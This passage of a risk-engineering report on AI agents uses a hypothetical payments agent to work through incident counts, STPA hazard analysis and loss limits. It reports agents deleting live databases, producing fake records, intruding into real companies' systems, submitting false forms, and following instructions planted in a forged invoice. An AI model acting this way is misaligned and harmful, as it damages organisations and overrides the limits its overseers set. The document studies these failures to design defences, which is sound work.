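Whichever date is right, at least ten weeks passed between the access and the notice. The direct damage seems to have been small. But until the owner of a system learns of an intrusion, they can't close the hole, check what else has changed, or tell anyone affected, so late detection or disclosure could have made a worse intrusion far more harmful. The case also shows that an agent's mistakes can harm an organisation that never agreed to deploy it, a risk that a company would miss if it listed only its own assets.

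A Google test from May 2026 is a clearer example of a false belief about the environment, because it depends on a configuration that people can inspect. Google was evaluating its Gemini model on a hacking exercise with fictional targets. According to AI Central, one target had the same web address as a real company, and a configuration error left the test connected to the open internet. Gemini guessed passwords to enter one company's system and used credentials from a public repository to enter two others. The evaluators were mistaken about the environment too, and had given the agent a task that was harmless only if the targets were not real.

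Test tasks have also reached real systems, according to a report Anthropic published in October 2026. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*, a Romanian article, says that in July the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent made-up information about an unsolved murder to an American police website during test tasks. Anthropic warned that models given impossible tasks may adopt unintended strategies. The Insider adds that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete, false visa applications through the US State Department's website. It is easy to leave web form submissions without a checkpoint, probably because they look much less dangerous than deleting a database.

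In a case from November 2026, a Railway engineer admitted testing AI agents on Primcloud, a rival cloud platform (Waqas, 2026, *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform*). Primcloud's founder says the agents looked for customers' secrets and scanned its network. No data was lost. Because a person directed the agents at Primcloud, the case is better evidence of how little prevents one employee from targeting another company's systems than of how agents fail.

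The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Harm | What made it large, or could have | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A live database deleted, then fake records | No checkpoint; only an instruction protected the live system | Why the agent produced fake records |
| Amazon, 2025 | A cost-analysis service down for about 13 hours | Excess permission and no effective checkpoint, if the press account is right | Whether an AI tool caused it |
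| PocketOS, April 2026 | A live database deleted and later recovered; days of disruption | Excess permission, no checkpoint, and backups on the same volume | Why the agent chose to delete the volume |
| Google test, May 2026 | Intrusion into three companies' systems | False belief about the environment; an open internet connection | How far the model's output reflected any sign that the targets were real |
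| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Access to non-public files | Late detection or disclosure | When OpenAI found out |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | A finished season lost; release delayed to 2027 | Failed backup | Whether an agent was involved at all |

### Why incident counts say little about risk

Halamish and Tokarev offer the most detailed count of such failures, and it is often cited. They collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026 and identified 344 cases in which agents harmed organisations. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand.

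Their best-known figure is 188, which they define in two ways. In one place it is the number of cases where an AI system caused direct harm without an outside attacker, and in another it is the number that involved live company systems. The main categories add up to a third total:

- 59 cases of poor access control, bypassed safeguards or agents acquiring extra permissions
- 22 cases of exposed data or secrets
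- 137 cases of real-world damage, made up of 65 deletions, 30 service or physical disruptions, 23 silent errors in data and 19 financial losses

That makes 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference. The cases are also rather mixed, and include self-driving taxis that froze in traffic and a user's complaint that an agent had moved about 1,446 units of a digital currency between two of the user's own wallets. Three supposedly separate incidents each involved a bill of $47,000 from an agent stuck in a loop. This could be a coincidence, but they could also be versions of the same story.

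Cyera sells a product meant to prevent this kind of damage. That does not make the count wrong, but it is a reason to settle the definitions before repeating it. RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news item from October 2026, put the 188 in its headline before that was done. It also reported an estimate, attributed to Cyera, that mandatory human approval of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. That may well be true, but a list of failures is poor evidence for it. Bad deletions stopped by an approval step rarely make the news, so the list contains few of the cases needed for a comparison.

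The count also cannot be converted into a failure rate, because nobody has a reliable figure for how many agents companies were running. If there were 20,000, 188 failures would be about one for every hundred agents, and if there were 2 million, about one for every ten thousand (both totals are invented). Many companies do not know how many agents they run themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* reports that 82 percent of respondents to a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year.

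The same problem affects trends. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They connect the rise with the spread of coding agents, which is reasonable, but wider use would produce more failures even if each agent were becoming safer. Growing press interest would also make more cases available to find.

Some kinds of failure are also more likely to become public than others. Halamish and Tokarev think that companies rarely disclose leaked secrets or excessive permissions, partly because these may cause no visible damage and partly because nobody may notice them. A deleted database is hard to hide from customers. Public records therefore probably over-represent deletions and under-represent the errors that matter most in an accounts department, such as a wrong entry that looks normal.

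Incident databases can also preserve early mistakes. The OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is labelled "AI generated" and lists "significant data loss", which Railway's account contradicts. The AI Incident Database entry on the same case gathers press articles, many of which draw on Crane's post. Halamish and Tokarev used both databases as sources, so a dozen reports of one failure may come from a single witness.

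Surveys avoid some of these problems because they also cover companies that have never made the news, but their results depend heavily on the question. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 65 percent of organisations had at least one cybersecurity incident caused by AI agents within a year. In a survey of 600 security chiefs by Trellix, another security company, the figure was 95 percent, but it counted any incident involving employees or other insiders that had some link to an agent or other autonomous system. Help Net Security notes that this figure doesn't show how many of the incidents were serious. On average, the Trellix respondents attributed 28 percent of insider incidents to AI or autonomous systems and 43 percent to careless or accidental acts by people.

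Trellix's respondents also estimated from memory that they need about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. If a fault in the wholesaler's agent took seven hours to detect, the agent could release 350 payments in that time at 50 invoices an hour, worth about $700,000 at the average amount.

Designers can act on a well-documented case without knowing how common it is. The PocketOS case shows that a test task can end in the loss of a live database because of a forgotten token, and removing such a token takes almost no effort. More expensive safeguards are harder to justify from a single case, because their value depends on how often the failure happens, which nobody has measured. Most publicly recorded failures also involve software work, and none of the cases above involves a forged letter about a supplier's bank details, so the wholesaler would have to work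 out for itself how that failure could happen.

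## Working out the worst plausible failures

Designers need to distinguish the worst failure anyone can imagine from the worst that could plausibly happen. A wholesaler would never finish preparing for every imaginable disaster with a payments agent, such as the agent emptying the bank account, committing the company to a ruinous contract, or talking someone at the bank into releasing the wages. But if it prepared only for mistakes it had already seen, it would miss the forged letter. Nuclear engineers have made this distinction since at least the early 1960s, and UK banks have had to make it since 2022.

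### Severe but plausible scenarios

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks and insurers, requires a firm to set an impact tolerance for each of its important services. This is the most disruption to the service that the firm can tolerate. It always includes a length of time, and may also include the number or value of interrupted transactions. The firm must then be able to stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios.

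When firms set a tolerance, the PRA expects them to assume that a disruption will happen and to ignore its cause and probability. This lets people agree on how much harm is too much before they argue about how it might happen. At the wholesaler, the finance director could work out how much money the company can lose in one incident and still pay its bills, without considering how an agent might lose it.

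Firms choose their own scenarios. The PRA suggests looking at past incidents and near misses at the firm, elsewhere in finance, and in other industries and countries. A firm can make a scenario more severe by assuming that more resources are unavailable, or that they stay unavailable for longer. The PRA wants firms to test some scenarios in which they expect to exceed the tolerance, so that the board can judge whether that is acceptable. It doesn't require them to stay within tolerance in circumstances that are "beyond severe or implausible", and it doesn't want them to spend much time on the relative probability of incidents.

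In *SYSC 15A.5 Scenario testing*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, lists five scenarios for firms to consider. The first, the corruption, deletion or manipulation of critical data, is the closest to what a faulty agent would do. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) adds that a service with unreliable data is outside its tolerance even if it keeps running. By that standard, an accounts department that pays every invoice on time but into the wrong accounts has failed.

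Both regulators leave firms to judge what is plausible, and the answer changes over time. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) describes recent outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare as severe but plausible, along with cyber-attacks on companies such as Jaguar and M&S. It warns that scenarios that once seemed implausible may now be more likely. After the PocketOS case, no company can call it far-fetched that an agent would find and use a forgotten token.

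### Design-basis accidents

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Design-basis accident* defines such an accident as one that a nuclear facility must be able to withstand without losing the systems that protect public health and safety. The facility may still be damaged. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s definition, damage to the fuel and releases of radioactive material must stay within authorised limits. Engineers also analyse some worse accidents to understand what the design can take. According to the NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents*, these are possible, but designers did not fully consider them because they seemed too unlikely.

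An earlier term was the "maximum credible accident", which the NRC explains as the accident whose consequences no other credible accident in the plant's lifetime would exceed. That is very close to the worst plausible failure, and its history shows how people can misuse the word "credible". *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a dispute that began in 1969 over whether a reactor might fail to shut down after a routine disturbance. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, and all four reactor manufacturers said the event was not credible. An official at the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US regulator, complained of "fake probabilities". Other experts' estimates ranged from one in 100 to one in 10,000, and even the lowest of these is 40 billion times General Electric's figure.

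General Electric made a better point when it argued that the regulator's list of accidents overlooked small mishaps that could lead to serious ones. In 1979, a fairly minor fault at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to a partial meltdown. NRC staff then wrote that accidents of that type "must now be considered credible". A company that looks only at its largest payments could similarly overlook an edit to a supplier's record that leads to serious harm.

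Engineers leave a margin beyond the line because it may be in the wrong place. The IAEA's *SSR 2/1 (Rev. 1)* (2024), a set of training slides on plant design, recommends enough margin to avoid "cliff edge effects", in which slightly worse conditions cause far greater harm. The wholesaler has a cliff edge too, because a loss that leaves it just unable to pay wages does much more damage than a slightly smaller one.

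### A test for plausibility

The wholesaler can apply these lessons by asking three questions about any failure that someone proposes:

- What would set it off? The answer must be a named trigger, such as a forged letter or a software update, and not just "the AI goes wrong".
- Does the agent have the access it would need? This means the access it really has, including any credentials it could find.
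- Does any step need a miracle? Examples are an agent guessing a long random password, or three unrelated safeguards all failing on the same afternoon.

Ordinary failings are plausible. Clerks skip checks when they are busy, and models sometimes follow planted instructions, as they did in Owiredu-Ashley's tests. General Electric's example also suggests that nobody should dismiss a failure by multiplying small probabilities they have no data for.

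The table applies the test to some invented failures.

| Proposed failure | Trigger | Access | Needs a miracle? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false account number diverts a large supplier's payments | A forged letter arrives in the invoice mailbox | Yes | No | Plausible |
| The agent pays the wages to a stranger | A forged letter | No, it can't reach the payroll system | | Not plausible with current access |
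| The agent sends its own request to the bank | The payment tool returns an error, and the agent looks for another way to pay | Only if someone has left a banking key within reach | No | Search for keys, then decide |
| Dozens of supplier records get wrong account numbers in one day | The provider updates the model | Yes | No, because one fault explains them all | Plausible |
| Dozens of unrelated typing errors all happen to produce one stranger's account number | None | Yes | Yes | Not plausible |

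The company needs to repeat the test whenever the agent gets a new tool or credential, because the earlier answers about access no longer hold. The test can also only sort failures that someone has already proposed, so the company needs hazard analysis to identify possible failures first.

### Looking for failures where nothing breaks

Engineers often look for failures using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they list a system's components, write down how each could fail, and trace the effects. At the wholesaler, this would identify faults such as a dropped connection to the bank or a document reader mistaking an 8 for a 3. FMEA is a sensible way to find such faults, but it starts by assuming that a component fails.

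The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents in which no component failed. A rental company in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the ferry's movement set off the devices, and nobody could drive the cars off at the other end.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Leveson's work on accidents, treats safety as a problem of control. It starts from harmful outcomes and works back to their causes. The computer scientist Kaffes, in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, recommends the same direction of work to companies adopting agents, though without a detailed method. Thomas (2020) divides STPA into four steps:

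1. Analysts list losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the company wants to prevent. A hazard, as the Finnish research institute VTT defines it, is a state that comes before a loss and that designers want to avoid.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. It includes both the commands, called control actions, and the feedback that comes back.
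3. They look for unsafe control actions. Thomas (2013) gives four kinds: a controller doesn't give a command that safety requires, gives an unsafe one, gives a potentially safe one too early or too late, or stops one too soon or applies it for too long.
4. They work out causal scenarios, which explain why a controller might do any of these things.

The last step often depends on the controller's process model, its internal picture of what it controls. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft lander whose legs vibrated as they unfolded, causing the sensors to send a false touchdown signal. The software's process model then showed that the craft had landed, so the software switched off the engines in mid-air. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers had expected the false signals, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements.

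Analysts then write constraints, conditions the system must always satisfy. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) do this by restating each hazard as something that must not happen. They also add "if-then" constraints for what the system should do if the hazard occurs anyway.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. With one of the related methods, they found that AI companies' published safety frameworks named someone who could expand an AI system's deployment but nobody with the matching power to reduce it. FMEA would probably miss this gap, because a missing decision-maker is not a component that can fail.

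It is less certain how much better STPA is overall. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found, plus many more, and cost less. But they are promoting their own method, and for details of some comparisons they refer readers to workshops devoted to it. Carlucci and colleagues warn that different analysts would plausibly identify different hazards. They see this as normal for such methods, which at least record the analysts' judgments so that others can challenge them. A company could therefore have two people draw the control structure separately and then compare their diagrams.

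### STPA for a change of bank details

The wholesaler can try the method on changing a supplier's bank details, the most worrying permitted action in its register. The two losses that matter most are paying someone the wholesaler doesn't owe and leaving a supplier unpaid, so that it stops delivering. The matching hazards are a supplier record that lists an account the supplier doesn't control and one that lists an account the supplier has closed.

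In the control structure, the agent requests a change to a supplier's account number, a clerk calls the supplier, and the accounts manager approves the change. The supplier database then stores the new number, and the payment tool uses it. Drawing the feedback shows that the bank confirms each payment reached the account on record, but nobody confirms that the account belongs to the supplier. The wholesaler learns that the account is wrong only when the supplier complains, which took ten working days in the earlier example.

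| Kind of unsafe action | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not making a necessary change | The supplier closes its old account, but the agent ignores the letter | Payments bounce and the supplier goes unpaid |
| Making an unsafe change | The agent enters an account that the supplier doesn't control | Every later payment goes astray |
| Changing at the wrong time | The new number takes effect before the clerk's call | Payments may leave before anyone has checked it |
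| Stopping too soon | The agent changes the account number but not the bank code | Payments bounce or reach a stranger |

Security reviews tend to concentrate on forbidden actions, so they can easily overlook the missed change. This failure also means that banning the agent from editing bank details would leave a problem, because somebody still has to make the genuine changes.

An unsafe change can result from an honest error. Suppose the wholesaler buys from two unrelated firms, Northfield Paper and Northfield Packaging. Packaging writes that it has changed banks, but the agent requests the change on Paper's record. If the clerk calls the number on Paper's record, Paper will say that it hasn't changed banks. But if the clerk calls the number in the letter, Packaging will truthfully confirm the new account, and the change will go through. Packaging would probably return any money meant for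 Paper, since it is a real supplier that wants to keep the wholesaler as a customer.

Forgery is harder to catch. A stranger emails an invoice in Paper's usual layout, with a line instructing the agent to update Paper's phone number. The agent can edit supplier records, so it makes the change, and nobody checks because the register mentions only bank details. A week later, a second document gives a new bank account. The clerk calls the number on file, as the register requires, and the forger answers. The accounts manager then approves the change, and the bank sends the payment to the new account.

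No component has broken at any point, although the model has followed an instruction from a stranger. An FMEA could list that as a failure of the model, but might well count the phone call as protection against it. The control structure makes the weakness easier to see, because the agent can edit the phone number that people use to check its work. From these scenarios, the wholesaler might write the following constraints:

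- No payment goes to a new account until a person has confirmed the account number with the supplier.
- The caller takes the phone number from the record that the agent wants to change, never from the incoming document.
- The agent cannot edit the contact details that people use for this check.
- If a change takes effect without confirmation, payments to that supplier stop until someone has made the call.

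### One fault in many agents

An unsafe change could also come from the model itself. Suppose the provider updates it, and the new version misreads a common invoice layout in which the supplier prints a finance company's account at the bottom. The agent now treats that account as the supplier's new one, so every invoice in that layout leads to a request for the same wrong change. Any other company whose agent runs on the same model may have the same problem that week.

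Adding a second agent to check the first helps less than it seems to. Suppose the first agent gets 1 percent of changes wrong and the checker misses 1 percent of errors (both rates are invented). If their mistakes are independent, one change in 10,000 is wrong and gets past both. But suppose that 10 percent of the first agent's errors come from a fault that both agents share, so the checker misses all of those. The proportion of changes that are wrong and get through is then:

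0.01 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.00109

That is about one in 900, or eleven times as many. The shared faults account for most of it, so making the checker more careful about everything else would barely help. The wholesaler could estimate the shared fraction by giving both agents the same difficult documents, but it would learn only about the faults those documents trigger.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail for the same reason. Wellock mentions a West German reactor where the same manufacturing defect had disabled all the relays for emergency shutdown, so having several didn't help. UK financial rules address the same risk. The PRA expects firms to consider related services that share resources, and the FCA lists the combined effect of disruptions to several services as a factor to consider when setting a tolerance.

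A checker built on another company's model should share fewer of the agent's faults, though a convincing forgery might still fool both models. A check by phone or by a fixed rule differs more from the agent. In the debates over nuclear reactor safety, a regulatory adviser argued for "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective", which seems a good standard for checks on an agent too.

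### Turning hazards into rules that software can check

PocketOS's written rules against destructive commands did not stop its agent. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to turn the results of STPA into rules that a program outside the agent can enforce.

One example is a calendar agent that resolves clashes between appointments. Its three tools list events, change an event and send an email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues involved, but the email reveals the medical appointment. This happens without an attacker and with each tool working correctly.

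Doshi and colleagues start with the people the agent affects and what they value, then identify a loss for each value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at a meeting value prompt news, so another loss is hearing about changes late. The researchers then ask what behaviour could cause each loss and write requirements in plain language. One requirement is that emails should contain only essential details about the event.

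A program can't reliably check a word like "essential", so the next step is to make the requirements exact. Under the rule for data flows, all details of an event must be kept private from anyone not attending it, information derived from private details is at least as private, and no email may include data that its recipient isn't allowed to see. Under the rule for the order of tool calls, the agent must send one email to every attendee immediately after each change to an event.

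The rules fall into four groups, to which the wholesaler's versions here are invented additions:

- A blocklist forbids some flows, such as private data entering an email. The wholesaler could block text in an incoming document from changing a supplier's phone number.
- A mustlist requires some steps, such as the emails after a change. The wholesaler could require a notice to the accounts manager after every edit to a supplier's record.
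- An allowlist lets safe steps go ahead without asking anyone, such as the first email to each attendee. The wholesaler could allow order searches.
- A confirmation rule makes the agent ask a person about uncertain or high-stakes steps, such as including private details in an email. The wholesaler could use this for bank details.

To apply such rules, the program needs information about which data are private and what each tool can do. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that makes labels for this information optional. Doshi and colleagues would require labels for a tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and how far to trust its output.

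They tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing systems mathematically. Its counterexample-finding program tried every possible sequence of steps up to a limited length. Without the rules, the program quickly found sequences that leaked private data, but with them it found none. The agent could still create and move events and notify people while following the rules.

This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and would work in a small, idealised system, but it doesn't show how they would perform in a working agent. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would intercept tool calls, tried the method on a range of real tools, or measured how often users would tire of requests for confirmation. The result also depends on correct labels. If someone marks the medical appointment as public, the rule will let it through.

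Doshi and colleagues recommend the method for agents with narrow tasks, because it is hard to state exact safety requirements for an agent that can do anything. They accept that such agents will be less autonomous and less useful in exchange for stronger guarantees. That trade seems reasonable for changes to bank details, which suppliers rarely make.

### Using language models for the analysis

STPA is slow because analysts must consider four kinds of unsafe action for every command from every controller. A growing number of researchers therefore have language models draft the analysis and engineers review it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) lists typical faults in these drafts. A model may cite a safety standard that doesn't exist, write a constraint too vague to test (such as "the system should be safe"), or give a confident verdict with no second opinion.

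Their own tool creates a blank entry for each combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe action. The model must either fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip the dull ones. However, the model also draws up the list of controllers and commands. If it leaves out the clerk who phones suppliers, the tool will create no entries about the call, and the finished table will still look complete.

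Tetteh and colleagues then had models analyse the tool itself and counted how many of 29 principles for such tools appeared in the results. One principle was that the tool should keep a log of every request to the model. A strong pair of Claude models recovered 26 principles and a weaker pair 15, so the choice of model matters. But the counts came from a program that searched for particular wording, and it agreed only modestly with a language model that judged the same material (0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The count also measures whether the results mention expected topics, not whether they find a failure that nobody expected.

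For the wholesaler, a language model is probably most useful for suggesting further triggers and unsafe actions after two people have made their own lists. Each suggestion would have to pass the same plausibility test. It would be better to use a different model from the one that runs the payments agent, because that model may fail to identify its own weaknesses.

### Failures that nobody imagines

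All of these methods depend on somebody thinking of the failure or at least recognising it. A careful analyst of anti-theft devices could easily have missed the danger before the ferries in Washington filled up with disabled cars. Failures are harder to foresee with agents because they choose their own steps, and a new version of the model may choose different ones.

Designers can partly get around this by limiting outcomes as well as causes, much as the PRA has firms set tolerances without considering what might go wrong. If the bank limits how much can leave the account each day, the limit applies whether the cause is a forged letter, a faulty update or something nobody has thought of. For this, the wholesaler needs a good list of losses rather than a complete list of their causes, which would be much longer.

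Limits on outcomes also rely on assumptions. Wellock quotes Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, on how engineers once relied on the containment building to hold in radioactivity whatever happened inside the reactor. In 1966, experts realised that a molten core might break through the building in the new, larger reactors. The wholesaler's bank limit could fail in a similar way if someone raises it for a busy season and forgets to lower it, or if the agent gains access to a second account. The limit also doesn't cover losses that don't pass through the bank, such as those from a leak of suppliers' prices.

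A limit can also be too strict to be useful. If the wholesaler set the daily maximum so low that no error could hurt it, the agent could not pay the $250,000 invoice. Hazard analysis helps the wholesaler decide which payments can safely have a higher limit and which need a person's approval first.

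## Setting the operating envelope and calculating the largest loss

The wholesaler can write an operating envelope with separate limits for different aspects of the agent's work, instead of one strict limit. It can then calculate how much money it could still lose within that envelope.

### The dimensions of an envelope

The table shows an invented envelope for the payments agent. It covers what the agent may do without a person's approval.

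| Dimension | Limit |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Match invoices to orders, query mismatches and release payments |
| Systems | The invoice mailbox, orders, supplier records and the payment tool, but not payroll |
| Data | Orders and invoices, with no supplier's prices in an email to another supplier |
| Counterparties | Suppliers on file, paid into accounts that a person has confirmed |
| Amount | Up to $5,000 for each invoice |
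| Rate | Up to 50 payments an hour |
| Duration | Working hours, until the end of the month |
| Conditions | The order records are up to date, the bank is confirming payments, and someone who can stop the agent is on duty |

The $5,000 limit is a compromise. If 20 of the 400 daily invoices exceed it (another invented figure), a clerk has to check those 20. A lower limit would reduce the possible loss but send the clerk more invoices, leaving less time for each. The limit applies to the whole invoice because an agent could otherwise pay a $12,000 invoice in three parts of $4,000. This could happen without an attacker, because the payment tool might reject the full sum and the agent might then look for another way to finish its task.

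IMDA recommends that an agent's permissions generally expire after a set time or at the end of a session. Adyen, a payments company, already lets customers set start and end dates for a transfer limit, so a higher limit for a busy season can expire automatically.

Conditions are the facts that the other limits depend on. If the order records are a week old, for example, the agent could pay for goods that the wholesaler has since cancelled. The World Economic Forum also includes the agent's users and the jurisdictions in which it acts. Jurisdiction would matter if the wholesaler started paying suppliers abroad.

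### What should happen at the edge

Engineers of self-driving cars have a similar concept, the operational design domain. SAE J3016, an industry standard, defines it as the conditions in which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", such as certain places, times of day and kinds of road (quoted in Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*).

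A second standard, ISO 34503, covers what must happen when a car reaches the edge of its domain. Either the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which aims to bring it to a stable stop, or a person who is ready to drive takes over. Engineers also design cars to continue at reduced performance after some faults. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), researchers increasingly use the domain for live monitoring, so that a car can limit its operation before it becomes unsafe.

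The payments agent could respond in the same three ways:

- It stops when the order records are out of date, because it can't match anything reliably.
- It hands over an $8,000 invoice to a clerk.
- It continues with less authority when the bank stops confirming payments. It can still match invoices, but it can't release any money.

Stopping can be unsafe. In earlier simulations, some of the same researchers found that a remotely driven car could endanger the traffic behind it if it lost its connection and braked in a straight line. Handing control to a remote operator can also fail. Brettin and colleagues describe a self-driving car that reaches a construction site outside its domain and calls an operator. If the connection then drops, the operator can't steer and the car's own software can't handle the site. They propose that a car should drive only where it can still reach a minimal risk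 condition by itself, though they illustrate this only with a worked example.

For the wholesaler, this means checking that each response would leave its affairs in an acceptable state. If the agent hands over invoices at six on a Friday evening, they will wait until Monday. That is fine for most, but a supplier that has already sent two reminders may stop delivering. The wholesaler needs to decide in advance which invoices are urgent and who deals with them when the agent stops.

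In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending operational design domains from cars to AI in general. Khlaaf argued that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks without first stating where it will operate.

Two papers from 2026 apply the idea to agents. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, separate whether an agent may act at all from how freely it may act. They describe this freedom with three settings: the level of autonomy, the permitted tools and actions, and the longest run before a checkpoint. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the software blocks that visit. The corridor to another is dim, so the robot may use it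 only at a limited speed. The rest of the plan goes ahead. This position paper only sketches a design and offers no evidence of how well the approach works in practice.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, address a situation closer to the wholesaler's. They argue that specifying an agent's domain is not enough, because an agent can take a much wider range of actions than a car. They propose that a financial firm state each agent's level of autonomy, its domain, the kinds of action it may and may not take, and the controls around it. They sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by reversibility, from reading data to creating or empowering other agents. Moving funds is among the irreversible classes.

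Such a statement is useful mainly because someone can prove it wrong. In Hsu and colleagues' scheme, the claim about the domain is wrong if the agent keeps working after leaving it, and the claim about controls is wrong if a documented control is missing from the running system. The wholesaler could test its envelope by giving the agent an $8,000 invoice and an out-of-date order list. Their paper is a working draft and reports no results from firms that have used the scheme.

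### Calculating the exposure

Once the limits are in place, the wholesaler can estimate its exposure:

exposure = actions per hour × loss per action × hours until stopped

The result can't exceed the funds within reach, which are the $3 million in the account. If every payment is wrong and for the maximum amount, and someone stops the agent after two hours, the exposure is:

50 × $5,000 × 2 = $500,000

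If someone stops it after half an hour, the exposure falls to $125,000.

These figures are deliberately pessimistic because their purpose is to find the largest possible loss. In two ordinary hours, the agent releases about $200,000, and most of it goes to the right suppliers. But a software update could plausibly cause a fault that sends every payment to the wrong place.

The agent normally handles 50 invoices an hour, so a rate limit of 50 an hour hardly affects its work. Without the limit, a faulty agent that released one $5,000 payment per second would empty the account in ten minutes, probably before anyone noticed.

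The least certain number in the formula is the time until someone stops the agent. The bank or the payment tool can enforce a maximum amount and a maximum rate, but two hours is a prediction of how quickly people will notice the problem, decide that it is serious and cut the agent off. At the detection and response times from Trellix's survey, the agent could keep paying for about 15 hours. The formula would then give $3.75 million, enough to empty the $3 million account. The wholesaler can therefore be sure of losing no more than $3 million through this account, but the $500,000 figure assumes that someone stops the agent within two hours. The wholesaler could lower the $3 million maximum by keeping most of the money in an account that the agent can't reach.

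The next step is to compare the exposure with what the company can bear. Suppose the finance director decides that the wholesaler can lose $150,000 in one incident and still pay its bills (also invented). An exposure of $500,000 is then too high. The wholesaler could keep the two-hour response and lower the payment limit instead:

$150,000 ÷ (50 × 2) = $1,500

But $1,500 is less than the average invoice, so a clerk might have to check a large share of the day's work. Stopping the agent within half an hour also meets the target while keeping the $5,000 limit, and would probably be cheaper if the wholesaler can find a reliable way to do it.

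### A slow failure within the limits

A faster response does nothing about a failure that looks normal. Suppose a forger gets several suppliers' bank details changed, perhaps because the forger also controls the phone numbers on file. The agent then sends ten payments of $5,000 a day to the false accounts. No payment is over the limit, and ten a day is far below the permitted rate. If nobody notices for five working days, the loss is:

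10 × $5,000 × 5 = $250,000

That is twice the exposure from a fast failure that someone stops within half an hour. After ten days, the time the supplier took to complain in the earlier example, the exposure would be $500,000, and halving the hourly rate limit would not reduce it.

The wholesaler needs a limit designed for this scenario, and it can work one out from the loss it can bear. It should plan for ten days, since it has no good reason to expect a complaint sooner:

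$150,000 ÷ 10 = $15,000 a day

This is the most the agent may pay each day to all recently changed accounts combined. If someone notices after five days, the loss is $75,000 instead of $250,000. Banks already use a similar restriction. Oracle's *Limits Definition*, a guide to its banking software, describes a "cooling period" for payees, during which a bank can block transfers or restrict their amount.

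The limit will also delay genuine payments. Suppose that 12 invoices a day, averaging $2,000 and totaling $24,000, come from suppliers that really have changed banks recently. The limit covers only seven of them, so the other five join a queue. After ten days, 50 invoices worth $100,000 would be waiting, and some suppliers would be getting impatient. A clerk could prevent this backlog by separately confirming the account for each of the five delayed invoices, which would take 50 minutes a day at ten minutes per invoice.

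Limiting the running total might cost less. The wholesaler could keep paying changed accounts as long as no more than $150,000 is waiting for suppliers to confirm receipt. This limit doesn't depend on guessing how long a fraud would go unnoticed. If genuine payments to these accounts came to $24,000 a day and suppliers confirmed them within five days, the unconfirmed total would reach $120,000 and no payments would be delayed. If suppliers took ten days, the total would reach the limit and some payments would have to wait. A forger who answers the supplier's phone could also confirm receipt, so the wholesaler should confirm it with someone other than the contact who approved the account change.

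Either limit should also cover payments that a clerk approves, because a clerk could approve the $250,000 invoice when the goods, the order and the amount are all correct but the account number is false. That one payment would cost as much as the slow failure did in five days.

### Knight Capital's $2 million limit

Stock traders faced these problems long before there were AI agents. On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its automated trading software, or about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, investigated. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, gives the following sequence:

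1. In late July, Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
2. The missed server still had old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched the old code on.
3. On August 1, 212 customer orders with that setting reached the missed server, which ran the old code.
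4. The old code had once counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code, so the server now kept sending orders.
5. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven correct servers. This activated the old code there too and made the problem worse.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back.

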